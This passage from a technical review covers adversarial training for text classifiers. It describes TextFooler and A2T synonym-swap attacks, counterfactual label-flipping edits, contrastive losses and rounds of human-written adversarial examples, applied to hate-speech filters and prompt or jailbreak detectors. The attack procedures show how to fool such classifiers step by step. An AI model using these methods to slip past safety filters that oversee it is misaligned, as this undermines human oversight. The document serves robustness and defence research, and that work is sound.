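Adversarial training changed which words had similar embeddings. After ordinary training, "bad" was the third-closest word to "good", presumably because the two words occur in the same kinds of sentence. After adversarial training, it was the nineteenth-closest. If words with opposite meanings have similar embeddings, a small shift can move a review from one meaning to the other, and adversarial training penalised the network for that.

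Miyato and colleagues offer the method only as a way to make a classifier more accurate on ordinary text, not as a defense against attackers. They note that a shifted vector corresponds to no word and that somebody typing a message has no access to the embeddings. They report no accuracy on rewritten reviews.

*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to larger pretrained networks such as BERT. Taking $K$ PGD steps on the embeddings normally requires $K$ extra passes through the network to produce one training example. But each pass can also produce the gradient for the weights with almost no extra computation. FreeLB starts from a random shift, takes $K$ steps towards a higher loss, saves the weight gradient at every step, and then updates the weights once with the average. The model therefore trains on $K$ shifted copies of each text instead of only the last.

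FreeLB raised BERT's average score on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4, and that of a stronger network, RoBERTa-large, from 88.5 to 88.8. BERT's accuracy on the film-review task rose only from 93.5% to 93.6%. Zhu and colleagues also reported results on ordinary text and set the security benefits aside. Accuracy on unaltered inputs rose in both papers, whereas adversarial training on photographs had lowered it.

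Zhu and colleagues call their adversary strictly stronger than one that edits text, because it can move embeddings to points that don't correspond to any word. This is true only within the radius $\varepsilon$. If a synonym's embedding is further than $\varepsilon$ from the original word's, the model has never trained against that substitution, even if it looks harmless to a reader.

### Searching for replacement words

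An attacker has to send real words. A program can look for them by paraphrasing whole sentences, for instance with a translation system, or by replacing single words with synonyms, which is easier to control. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, took the second route with a program called TextFooler. It sees only the classifier's scores and works through a text greedily:

1. Delete each word in turn, record how far the score for the correct label falls, and rank the words by that fall. Leave out words such as "the" and "when".
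2. For the highest-ranked word, collect up to 50 synonyms from a set of embeddings built to separate synonyms from antonyms. Keep those with the same part of speech.
3. Put each synonym into the sentence and discard it if a second network, which measures how similar two sentences are, rates the new sentence as too different.
4. If any remaining synonym changes the classifier's decision, use the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, and stop. Otherwise use the one that lowers the score most, and go on to the next word.

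An invented example shows the score moving while the label stays put. Suppose a classifier flags unfavourable film reviews by adding up one weight per word, and reads "A dull film with a famous cast." The word "dull" has a weight of 1.9, and everything else adds up to −0.6. The raw score is 1.3 and the score 0.79, so the classifier correctly flags the review. Without "dull" the score would be 0.35. No other word matters nearly as much, so the program tries to replace that one:

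| Word | Weight | Score | Is the review still unfavourable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull (original) | 1.9 | 0.79 | Yes |
| boring | 2.1 | 0.82 | Yes |
| lifeless | 0.3 | 0.43 | Yes |
| quiet | −0.4 | 0.27 | Not clearly |

The score drops below 0.5 with "lifeless", although the reviewer's opinion hasn't changed, so the new sentence is a hard positive. Its gradient on the raw score has a size of 0.57, compared with 0.21 for the original, and training on it raises the weights of "lifeless" and the other words in the sentence. The word "quiet" lowers the score further, but "a quiet film" might well be praise. If the similarity check accepts the sentence with "quiet", the program will give it the old label and teach the classifier to treat "quiet" as a sign of a bad review.

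Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 test examples from each of several collections. BERT, then one of the best text classifiers available, did badly on all of them:

| Collection | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes (film-review sentences) | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% |
| IMDB (whole film reviews) | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% |
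| AG's News (topics) | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% |

Two older kinds of network did even worse, and one of them misclassified every attacked IMDB review. The attack queried BERT an average of 166 times for a film-review sentence and 1,134 times for a whole review.

BERT stopped being a leading language model long ago, but these figures still matter for prompt detectors because the version tested has 110 million parameters, roughly the size of a small detector.

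### Training on the replacements

TextFooler is slow for use in training, which needs new examples whenever the model changes. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, built a faster attack called A2T. It ranks all the words in a single forward and backward pass, using the gradient of the loss with respect to their embeddings, instead of deleting them one by one. It also checks sentence similarity with a smaller network. A2T took 5,988 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews, compared with 17,268 for TextFooler.

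Yoo and Qi trained a classifier on clean data for one pass through the training set. Before each of three further passes, they attacked the current model until they had successful rewrites equal to 20% of the training set, and then trained on the clean texts and the rewrites together, minimising

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \alpha\, L(\theta, x_{\text{adv}}, y), \qquad \alpha = 1.$$

Unlike the min–max formula, this loss keeps the original text in training. It also uses the first successful rewrite $x_{\text{adv}}$ that a greedy search finds, though another rewrite may produce a higher loss.

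The results for BERT follow. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that changed the classifier's decision, so lower is better. SNLI is a collection of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other.

| Collection | Clean accuracy, ordinary → A2T training | Success of A2T attack | Success of TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 94.0% → 94.5% | 42.9% → 12.7% | 85.0% → 66.0% |
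| Rotten Tomatoes | 85.4% → 85.6% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 91.6% → 90.6% |
| Yelp | 96.3% → 96.7% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 55.9% → 57.9% |
| SNLI | 90.3% → 90.2% | 53.3% → 15.6% | 97.5% → 92.2% |

If the attacks started only from texts the classifier had got right, these rates imply that accuracy on IMDB under the A2T attack rose from about 54% to 82%. Under TextFooler, it rose from about 14% to 32% on IMDB and only from 7% to 8% on Rotten Tomatoes. Most of the protection was therefore against the attack used in training, but some carried over to other attacks. Yoo and Qi tried four attacks from earlier work on two networks and four datasets, and A2T training lowered the success rate in 30 of the 32 combinations, though often by very little.

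The measured robustness of such a classifier depends heavily on how it is tested. Yoo and Qi collected 1,000 TextFooler rewrites of IMDB reviews that had fooled the ordinary BERT, and the A2T-trained BERT classified 94% of them correctly. But when TextFooler generated new attacks against the retrained model, two thirds succeeded, because that model had weak spots of its own that the old rewrites didn't test. Anyone who retrains a detector on a list of missed attacks and then measures recall on similar attacks from the same list will likewise overestimate its robustness.

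On IMDB, a model trained with rewrites of 20% of the texts was more robust than models trained with rewrites of a larger share. Some of the benefit of adversarial training may come from more varied text. Adding reviews that had been translated into German and back, with no attack involved, lowered the success rate of the A2T attack on IMDB from 42.9% to 33.1%.

A search can miss failures, so another group of methods tries to prove that there are none. Yoo and Qi describe work from 2019 that computes a box containing every internal state the network could reach through allowed substitutions, and trains the network to give the same answer throughout the box. Such a guarantee is called *certified robustness*, and researchers are still pursuing it, as in *S-GBT* (2026). *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) also concerns synonym swaps, so the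 problem from the BERT years remains. But the proof covers only the list of allowed substitutions, so it doesn't apply to a real synonym that the list omits. If the list includes a word that changes the label, the classifier has to give a wrong answer to meet the guarantee.

### How many rewrites really keep the label?

Jin and colleagues report that human judges still classified TextFooler's rewrites correctly and found them similar in meaning to the originals. Morris and colleagues doubted the similarity finding, since judges may call two texts "similar" just because most of the words match. They instead asked judges to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, and set 4 ("agree") as the pass mark. TextFooler's rewrites averaged 3.28, and those of an earlier program, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70.

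One TextFooler rewrite of a film review replaced "riveting" with "baffling", "romantic" with "sappy" and "ride" with "motorbike". BERT classified the original as positive and the rewrite as negative. This counted as a successful attack, but negative looks like the correct label for the rewrite.

An automatic checker also found more grammatical errors in the rewrite than in the original for half of TextFooler's outputs and about a third of GeneticAttack's. Judges who saw original and rewritten film-review sentences in random order could tell which were which 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

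Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search but made its filters much stricter. They raised the required similarity between the old and new word to 0.9 and between the two sentences to 0.98, values they had chosen from human ratings, and rejected any swap that introduced a grammatical error. The average rating for meaning rose to about 4. Far fewer attacks on BERT succeeded:

| Collection | Success with original filters | Success with strict filters |
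|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The limit on word similarity caused most of the drop in the attack's success rate. Removing it raised the rate on IMDB from 13.9% to 87.1%, whereas removing the grammar check raised it only to 15.0%.

The judges rated meaning, and a rewrite can change a review's meaning somewhat without turning praise into blame, so their ratings don't show that five out of six successful attacks on IMDB were invalid. This difference between meaning and label would explain why the ratings were low even though Jin and colleagues found that people still gave the rewrites the right label. Strict thresholds also reject good synonyms along with bad ones. The true rate of label-preserving failures probably lies between the two columns, and people would have to check the labels to find it.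 Even under the strict filters, changing "film" to "films" was enough to flip BERT's classification of a review that told readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack.

A bad filter also harms training. Yoo and Qi tried a version of A2T that took its replacements from a language model, which suggests words that fit the context. In "a dull film", words that fit include "great". Training on these rewrites lowered clean accuracy for BERT on all four collections, from 90.3% to 87.9% on SNLI. They blame rewrites whose meaning had changed but whose label had not been updated. Programs that rewrite malicious prompts run the same risk. (An edit that changes the label on purpose is useful training material, provided that somebody corrects the label.)

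Good filters don't guarantee a more robust classifier. Morris and colleagues attacked all 9,595 training sentences from Rotten Tomatoes, which gave 7,382 rewrites with the original filters and 825 with the strict ones. They added each set to the training data and retrained BERT. The loosely filtered rewrites slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary sentences and the strictly filtered ones slightly raised it, but neither made BERT significantly harder to attack. The lack of a robustness gain contradicts an earlier result from Jin and colleagues but fits Yoo and Qi's A2T results, in which training hardly protected BERT against TextFooler on the same collection. A2T's clear gains in robustness were on longer reviews and against attacks like the one used in training. Yoo and Qi generated new rewrites against the current model before every training pass instead of once at the start.

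## What does a small edit that flips the label teach a classifier?

Label-preserving rewrites train a classifier to keep its score steady when the surface of a text changes. But the score also has to change when a small edit changes the correct label. A classifier that gave every text the same label would be useless, even though no rewrite could change its decision. Training only on label-preserving changes can make a classifier worse at responding to edits that change the correct label.

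### When robust classifiers ignore real changes

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, demonstrated the problem with images. Adversarial training assumes that no change up to size $\varepsilon$ alters the correct label. Write $O(x)$ for the label that people would give an image $x$, $y$ for its original label, and $\bot$ for "no recognisable label". The smallest change that breaks the assumption has size

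$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\Delta\| : O(x+\Delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, training teaches the model to give the wrong answer for at least one image. If $\varepsilon$ is smaller, the model can still fail on harmless changes, because some of those are larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$. Shifting a handwritten digit sideways, for example, changes many pixels but not the digit. A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a perfect one is as hard as solving the classification task. With a perfect measure, images with the same label would always be closer together than images with different labels, so one could classify any new image by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

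The experiment used MNIST's handwritten digits. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations. It then changed the original to look more like that image, with a limit on how much each pixel could change. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labeled the altered images, mixed with ordinary digits. An edit counted as successful if at least 70% of the labels agreed on a new digit. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 of its range, 37% of the program's edits and 88% of the handmade ones succeeded.

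One of the networks tested came with a proof that, for 87% of ordinary test digits, no change within that limit could alter its correct answer. On the 100 digits edited by the program, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the digits edited by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even when the edit has changed which digit people see.

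Networks without such proofs had the same weakness. Tramèr and colleagues tested networks on digits that people read differently after pixel changes of up to 0.3. An undefended network agreed with people on 33% of them, and a network trained with PGD on none. These percentages come from few images, since only 21 of the program's 100 edits succeeded at this limit. But they also trained a series of networks with increasing values of $\varepsilon$, and the larger the changes in training, the less often the network agreed with people about the edited digits.

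These networks still do well on ordinary test digits because some shortcuts are very robust. In MNIST's tidy images, the number of bright pixels predicts 8s fairly well, even after pixel changes of 0.4, though it has little to do with whether an image shows an 8. Adding shifted and rotated copies to the training data made the networks agree with people more often, but the ones trained against large pixel changes still did worse than the undefended network.

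If some rewritten attacks no longer contain an order to the model but are still labeled as attacks, a prompt detector trained on them could learn to flag harmless text.

### Reversing the opinion in a film review

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, collected small edits that flip a review's label. They left out the longest fifth of the IMDB reviews and drew 2,500 from the rest, half favourable and half unfavourable. They paid crowd workers $0.65 per review to revise the text so that the opposite label applied, while keeping it coherent and making no unnecessary changes.

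Workers swapped adjectives, changed a rating of 3 stars to 8, or put quotation marks around a compliment to make it sarcastic. Two workers edited each review. The researchers read every revision, rejected about 2%, and kept one randomly chosen revision per review. This left 1,707 pairs for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing. A training set that combines originals with such revisions is called *counterfactually augmented data*, because each revision shows how the review might have read if the writer had the opposite opinion.

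The table gives the accuracy of two of the five kinds of model they trained, BERT and a support vector machine, which adds up one weight per word.

| Training reviews | SVM on originals | SVM on revisions | BERT on originals | BERT on revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,707 revisions | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both (about 3,400) | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
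| About 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| 19,000 originals and 1,707 revisions | 87.8% | 76.2% | 93.2% | 93.9% |

When trained only on originals, the support vector machine did no better than guessing on the revisions, and even 19,000 originals raised its accuracy to only 60.9%. It had given large weights to words such as "horror" (unfavourable) and "romantic" (favourable), which workers had no reason to change when they reversed the opinion. BERT was much more accurate on the revisions, so most of them were not hard examples for it. Its pretraining on a large amount of other text may explain the difference.

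The arithmetic of the loss explains why adding the revisions helps. Take a classifier that adds up word weights and scores how likely a review is to be unfavourable, so that $y = 1$ for an unfavourable review. It gives the score $p$ to an unfavourable review of a horror film and $q$ to the favourable revision. The gradient on the weight of a word is then

$$\underbrace{p-1}_{\text{only in the original}} \qquad \underbrace{q}_{\text{only in the revision}} \qquad \underbrace{(p-1)+q}_{\text{in both}}.$$

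Suppose the classifier relies on "horror" and scores both the original review and its revision 0.7. With the original alone, the gradient on "horror" is −0.3, so training raises its weight further. With the pair, the gradient is −0.3 + 0.7 = 0.4, so training lowers the weight. Words that only the original contains, such as "dull", gain weight, and words that only the revision contains lose weight. Once the scores reach 0.9 for the original and 0.1 for the revision, the gradient on "horror" is zero, while the edited words still have gradients of −0.1 and 0.1.

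Breaking the shortcut slightly reduces accuracy on originals. Compared with training on the same number of reviews without revisions, training on the combined set lowered accuracy on originals by 1.4 points for the support vector machine and 1.7 for BERT, but raised accuracy on revisions by 33 and 9 points, respectively.

The gain on revisions probably overstates the benefit, because workers following the same instructions wrote the revisions for both training and testing, and a model can learn their editing habits. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell originals from revisions, it was right 77.3% of the time. Their tests on other collections avoid this problem. With equal amounts of training data, the revisions raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. Across five kinds of model and three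 collections, accuracy fell in only one of the fifteen combinations.

### Testing a model around one example

Label-flipping edits can also serve as a test. Gardner and colleagues define a contrast set as any sample of inputs from the neighbourhood of one test example, with their correct labels. The writers usually choose inputs whose label differs from that of the original. A model is consistent on a contrast set only if it gets the original and every edited version right:

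$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{contrast sets with every answer correct}}{\text{all contrast sets}}.$$

Adversarial examples leave the correct label unchanged, and they also differ from contrast sets in how people make them. People search for adversarial examples by querying a particular model. Gardner and colleagues recommend that experts on the data, preferably the people who collected it, write contrast sets without looking at any model's answers, because looking would bias the set towards that model's quirks. For most of their ten datasets, an edit took one to three minutes.

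Good models did worse on the edited examples in all ten collections, by between 4.6 and 25.7 points. Four of the collections report plain accuracy on tasks that are easy to describe:

| Task | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review favourable? (IMDB) | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Does a statement support a claim? | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
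| Is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |

Difficulty alone doesn't explain why the models did worse on the edited examples. On the film reviews, people who hadn't written the edits scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions. On three other datasets, people's scores fell by between 1.2 and 6.8 points, less than the models' scores did.

The figures for film reviews also show what kind of mistake BERT made. Each contrast set paired an original review with one edited version. BERT got 84.2% of the edited reviews right but got both reviews right in only 77.8% of pairs, so in 6.4% of pairs it got the edited review right and the original wrong. That is about its whole error rate on originals, so it almost never got both wrong. In nearly all of the 22% of pairs where it didn't get both right, it therefore got exactly one right. Since the two correct labels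 are opposite, it must have given both reviews the same label. BERT was ignoring edits that mattered, as Tramèr's networks had, even though it had no adversarial training.

Errors on a contrast set can show that a model's decision boundary is in the wrong place, but a perfect score doesn't prove it is correct, because nobody can label every text close to the original.

### What the edits leave out

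The cancellation that removes weight from "horror" also applies to every other word the pair shares, including useful ones. *PairCFR* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a two-feature classifier. One feature changes sign when the label flips, and the other, the context, stays the same. If both weights start at zero, both texts score 0.5. If the edited feature is +1 in the original and −1 in the revision, the gradient on its weight is $(0.5-1)\times 1 + 0.5\times(-1) = -1$. The gradient on the context's weight is $(0.5-1)+0.5 = 0$, so training can separate the pair without using the context.

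Joshi and He (2022) objected that counterfactual training can make a classifier depend on the edited words. If workers mostly replace "good" with "bad", for example, the classifier may misread "This movie is not that good." According to Qiu and colleagues, Joshi and He found that the edited features are reliable but can keep a model from learning other reliable features that nobody edited.

Some of Qiu and colleagues' own results support the objection. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using either originals alone or the same amount of data with revisions included. On a separate test set called Negation, the revisions lowered accuracy from 41.0% to 35.4% for BERT and from 52.5% to 45.8% for RoBERTa. (These scores varied by several points between training runs.)

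One remedy is to use more varied edits, since a single revision shows only one way of reversing an opinion and people choose different ways. When Kaushik and colleagues compared the edits two workers had made to the same review, the places they changed overlapped by only 25.5% on average. Qiu and colleagues trained the model T5 on between one and four edited versions of each sentence pair. Its average accuracy on other datasets rose from 58.6% with one version to 64.5% with four, compared with 61.2% when it was trained on 20,000 unedited pairs. But the training set also grew from 3,300 to 8,300 examples, so part of the gain may come from size alone.

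Another remedy is to relax the rule against unnecessary changes. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to generate looser versions of a text, which reverse the sentiment but may change much more of the wording. Training on these versions improved sentiment classification on both familiar and unfamiliar collections, and in some settings worked better than training on handwritten edits. But as the gradients above show, a pair can cancel only the weight of words that both texts contain, so every extra word an edit replaces is another possible shortcut.

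### Using the pair in the loss

The ordinary loss treats an original and its revision as two unrelated examples. Contrastive learning can use the fact that they belong together. The version for labeled data is the supervised contrastive loss, which Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, write as

$$L_{\text{con}} = \sum_{i} \frac{-1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{e^{z_i \cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{p' \in P(i)} e^{z_i \cdot z_{p'}/\tau} + \sum_{n \in N(i)} e^{z_i \cdot z_n/\tau}}.$$

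Here $z_i$ is the network's representation of text $i$ as a point on a sphere of radius 1, and $z_i \cdot z_p$ is the similarity of two texts. $P(i)$ contains the other texts in the batch with the same label as text $i$, and $N(i)$ contains those with a different label. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar texts. Lowering the loss brings texts with the same label together and moves the others away.

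The revision of text $i$ has the opposite label, so it goes into $N(i)$. Because it shares most of its words with the original, it dominates the sum. Take an unfavourable review as the anchor, with $\tau = 0.1$ and three other texts in the batch:

| Text | Similarity to anchor | $e^{\text{similarity}/\tau}$ | Share of the denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another unfavourable review | 0.6 | 403 | 4.7% |
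| Favourable revision of the anchor | 0.9 | 8,103 | 95.2% |
| Unrelated favourable review | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.03% |

The loss for this anchor is $-\log 0.047 \approx 3.05$. Without the revision it would be 0.007, and the anchor would barely change the network. The gradient with respect to each negative's similarity is that negative's share of the denominator divided by $\tau$, so it is about 3,000 times as large for the revision as for the unrelated review. Each text in a matched pair is therefore a hard negative for the other, without any mining, provided that both are in the same batch.

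Once training has reduced the revision's similarity to 0.2, its term falls to 7.4, and the unrelated review's term is no longer negligible by comparison. Qiu and colleagues consider such unrelated negatives essential. These negatives differ from the anchor in context as well as in the edited words, so separating them from it requires features that the edits did not change. PairCFR therefore puts each original and its revisions in the same batch with other texts, and adds a contrastive loss of this kind to the ordinary loss. The results below are average accuracies over several training runs, and all three methods used the same amount of training data.

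| Task and network | Test texts | Originals only | With revisions, ordinary loss | With revisions, PairCFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, BERT | Same collection | 90.2% | 88.2% | 89.6% |
| Sentiment, BERT | Other collections | 85.4% | 86.3% | 87.7% |
| Sentence pairs, BERT | Same collection | 78.9% | 73.5% | 75.4% |
| Sentence pairs, BERT | Other collections | 52.4% | 52.7% | 55.6% |
| Sentence pairs, RoBERTa | Same collection | 85.2% | 80.9% | 82.1% |
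| Sentence pairs, RoBERTa | Other collections | 64.7% | 63.8% | 66.8% |

With the ordinary loss, adding the revisions barely helped BERT on unfamiliar sentence pairs and slightly hurt RoBERTa. With the contrastive loss, both models gained 2 to 3 points over training on the originals alone. The contrastive loss matters more than putting each original and its revision in the same batch. For BERT on sentiment, the batching added 0.3 points on other collections, the contrastive loss added 0.8, and the two together added 1.3. Larger batches helped at first, but then accuracy levelled off or fell slightly, perhaps because too many unrelated negatives outweigh the pair.

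If nobody has written revisions, a program can search existing texts for hard negatives, as Kim and colleagues did for implicit hate speech. Because replacing a word with a synonym can make a hateful sentence harmless or the reverse, they used the anchor itself as the positive, processed a second time with different parts of the network randomly switched off. With RoBERTa, their method raised average macro-F1 over four test sets from 60.4 to 63.3, compared with 61.2 for contrastive training without selected negatives. On tweets from the training collection, the gain over ordinary training was only 0.2. A text found by search usually differs from the anchor in many words, so it isolates the deciding feature less cleanly than a written edit, but it takes no annotator time.

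Jiang and colleagues compared two ways of choosing pairs to train a multilingual jailbreak detector, using English prompts translated into ten other languages. The first followed the formula above, treating all jailbreaks as positives for each other and all harmless prompts as negatives. The resulting detector caught 97.3% of jailbreaks, and 99.7% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. The second treated only translations of the same prompt as positives and everything else as negatives. That detector caught every jailbreak but raised noticeably more false alarms, probably because its loss also pushed unrelated jailbreaks away from each other and so did not distinguish jailbreaks from harmless prompts.

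The comparison used only 60 test prompts in eleven languages, and the figures for the better strategy come from the best of five runs. The F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, was 98.5% in that run and averaged 97.3%. Jiang and colleagues also report 96.8% for the same network trained on the same translations with an ordinary loss, so the contrastive loss may have added as little as half a point. In their ablation, however, removing it lowered the score by 4.2 points. Because translations preserve the label, the experiment is better evidence about which positives to choose than about label-flipping edits.

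The contrastive loss can't replace the ordinary classification loss. When Jiang and colleagues trained a detector with the contrastive loss alone, recall was 100% but only half of the flags were correct. Half of the test prompts were jailbreaks, so the detector must have flagged everything. The contrastive loss had arranged the prompts in embedding space, but the classifier hadn't learned where to draw its boundary.

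### Why the gains vary from task to task

Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, tried counterfactual training on sentiment, sexism and hate speech. They kept the size of each training set fixed and replaced half of the originals with edited texts, or a quarter for sexism. The figures are BERT's macro-F1 without and with the edits:

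| Task | Same collection | Another collection |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.89 → 0.85 | 0.83 → 0.85 |
| Sexism | 0.84 → 0.81 | 0.56 → 0.66 |
| Hate speech | 0.98 → 0.93 | 0.63 → 0.66 |

Scores fell on the familiar collection every time, as one would expect if the edits remove shortcuts that work there. The gains elsewhere ranged from 2 points to 10. Sen and colleagues attribute part of the variation to the type of edit. Changing what defines the class, such as replacing "females" in a sexist sentence, worked better than general devices such as negating a clause, especially for sexism. About 79% of the sexism edits changed a gender word, but only 23% of the hate speech edits changed a word for a group. That can't be the whole explanation, because 98% of the sentiment edits changed a word that expresses feeling, and sentiment gained least. (It also had the least room to improve.)

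The sexism edits all turned sexist texts into harmless ones, so they could supply hard negatives but no hard positives. The F1 score for the sexist class still rose from 0.42 to 0.62 on the other collection when a model was trained on these edits, though such training might be expected to make it miss more sexist texts.

Sen and colleagues also replaced words in the test texts with synonyms, and concluded that counterfactual training doesn't affect a model's robustness to such changes. Their results for sentiment and sexism support this, since scores fell by similar amounts for models trained with and without edits. But for hate speech, the model trained with label-flipping edits lost more. The synonyms lowered its macro-F1 from 0.93 to 0.85, compared with a drop from 0.98 to 0.96 for the model trained on originals.

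## What happens when people search for a classifier's errors round after round?

Gardner and colleagues advised the writers of contrast sets not to look at any model's answers. Other researchers do the opposite. They let people watch a classifier's verdicts while they write, and reward them for texts that it gets wrong:

1. Train a classifier on existing data.
2. Ask people to write texts that it misclassifies, and show them its verdict after each attempt.
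3. Ask other people to check the writers' labels.
4. Retrain the classifier with the new texts and return to step 2.

This loop resembles the one Sung and Poggio used for detecting faces, except that people write new examples instead of searching existing ones. The main experiments with this loop date from 2019 to 2022 and used BERT and similar networks.

### Writing only the offensive messages

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) used the loop to improve a classifier for offensive messages. They started with a BERT classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowdworkers tried to write messages that the classifier rated safe but that would be unacceptable in a friendly chat with a stranger. From the second round on, a message counted only if both the original classifier and the latest one rated it safe.

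The researchers collected 1,000 messages that fooled the classifier in each of three rounds. The workers' average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third, as the classifier became much harder to fool.

For comparison, workers also wrote 3,000 offensive messages without trying to fool a classifier. About 18% of these contained an obscenity, compared with 1% to 3% of the messages written to fool one. Workers trying to fool a classifier relied more on negation, figures of speech and knowledge of the world. On test messages from the third round, a classifier trained on the ordinary offensive messages had an F1 score of 13.7%, while one trained on all three adversarial rounds scored 59.9%.

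But the adversarial training also caused more false alarms. On the original Wikipedia comments, recall rose from 81.5% to 86.1%, while the share of flags that were correct fell from 85.3% to 71.4%. In a set of 1,000 comments, 100 of them offensive, the classifier would catch about 5 more offensive comments and raise about 21 more false alarms. Training on the ordinary offensive messages instead lowered the share of correct flags only to 82.2%.

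The likely reason is that workers wrote adversarial examples of only one class. The safe messages came from small talk between strangers, so the new training data contained many hard positives but few hard negatives. (Part of the change may also come from the threshold, because Dinan and colleagues tuned each classifier's final bias on messages like those it had trained on.)

In a further round, workers had to continue a conversation instead of writing a message from scratch. Their average score rose to 2.89, even though they faced the best classifier so far. One reply, "reading the menu doesnt count", is an insult only because the other person has just said they like reading more than cooking. A version of BERT that received the earlier conversation, separated from the final message, had an F1 score of 66.4%, compared with 59.0% without it. Hard examples of this kind are of limited use to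 a prompt detector that receives one string at a time.

### When the writer is wrong and the model is right

A text that seems to fool a classifier may just be mislabeled. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) measured how often this happened. Their workers received a passage and one of three labels (definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither) and wrote a sentence to fit the label. They saw the model's probabilities and kept trying until it made a mistake or they ran out of attempts. Two other people then checked each apparent error, and a third settled disagreements.

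The first round used BERT. In the later rounds, each attempt used a model chosen at random from a group of RoBERTa models, so that workers could not exploit the quirks of a single model.

| Round | Model disagreed with the writer | Checkers confirmed the error | Average attempts per confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.4 |
| 2 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 6.4 |
| 3 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 6.4 |

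The third round used more varied passages, which may explain why the error rate stopped falling. On Wikipedia passages alone, it fell to 6.9%.

The table also implies that 38% of the apparent errors in the first round failed the check, and about half in the later rounds. As with mined negatives, a larger share of the apparent errors had wrong labels when the model was better. Nie and colleagues found confirmed errors much more useful for training than unchecked texts when the training sets were the same size. In the later rounds, training on the unchecked texts gave accuracy no better than guessing.

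After the new data was added, RoBERTa's accuracy stayed at 92.6% on one older collection of sentence pairs and rose from 90.8% to 91.0% on another. The workers had written sentences for all three labels, unlike those who wrote only offensive messages for Dinan's filter.

### Hard examples of both classes

*Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) combined the loop with label-flipping edits. Twenty trained annotators produced 41,255 texts over four rounds, 54% of them hateful. The first classifier was a RoBERTa model trained on about 469,000 texts from eleven public collections. The annotators tried to write hateful texts that the classifier would miss and harmless texts that it would flag.

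In the first round, annotators could write whatever they liked. From the second round on, half of the texts were copies of the other half, edited to flip the label, so the texts formed matched pairs. Annotators made these edits without seeing the classifier's predictions. To make a hateful text harmless, they might change its target from an ethnic group to the local council, turn the insult into praise, negate the claim, or quote it to comment on it.

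Vidgen and colleagues also gave the annotators more guidance as the project went on. In the second round, they supplied a list of 22 kinds of difficult text, ten hateful and twelve harmless. In the third and fourth rounds, annotators took inspiration from real hateful posts. In the fourth, they also looked for difficult harmless texts, such as neutral discussions of a group. Other annotators checked the labels, and experts settled disputes.

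The table gives the error rate of the classifier that annotators faced in each round:

| Round | All texts | Hateful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.7% | 49.2% | 64.6% |
| 2 | 34.3% | 29.7% | 38.9% |
| 3 | 27.8% | 35.1% | 20.5% |
| 4 | 27.7% | 31.7% | 23.7% |

The rate of false alarms fell by nearly two thirds between the first and last rounds, and the rate of missed hateful texts fell by about a third. These rates aren't fully comparable across rounds, because the annotators became more skilled and only the first round consisted entirely of texts written with live feedback.

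Tests on a fixed set of texts are more informative. On the fourth-round test set, the original classifier had a macro-F1 of 60.9. Adding the first round's data left the score at 60.9, then adding the second round's raised it to 74.8 and the third's to 76.0. The second round's data improved the score far more than the first's, though there was slightly less of it. A classifier trained only on first-round texts scored 52.4 on the same test, compared with 74.9 for one trained only on second-round texts. This may be because the second round introduced matched pairs, but it also introduced the list of difficult kinds of text.

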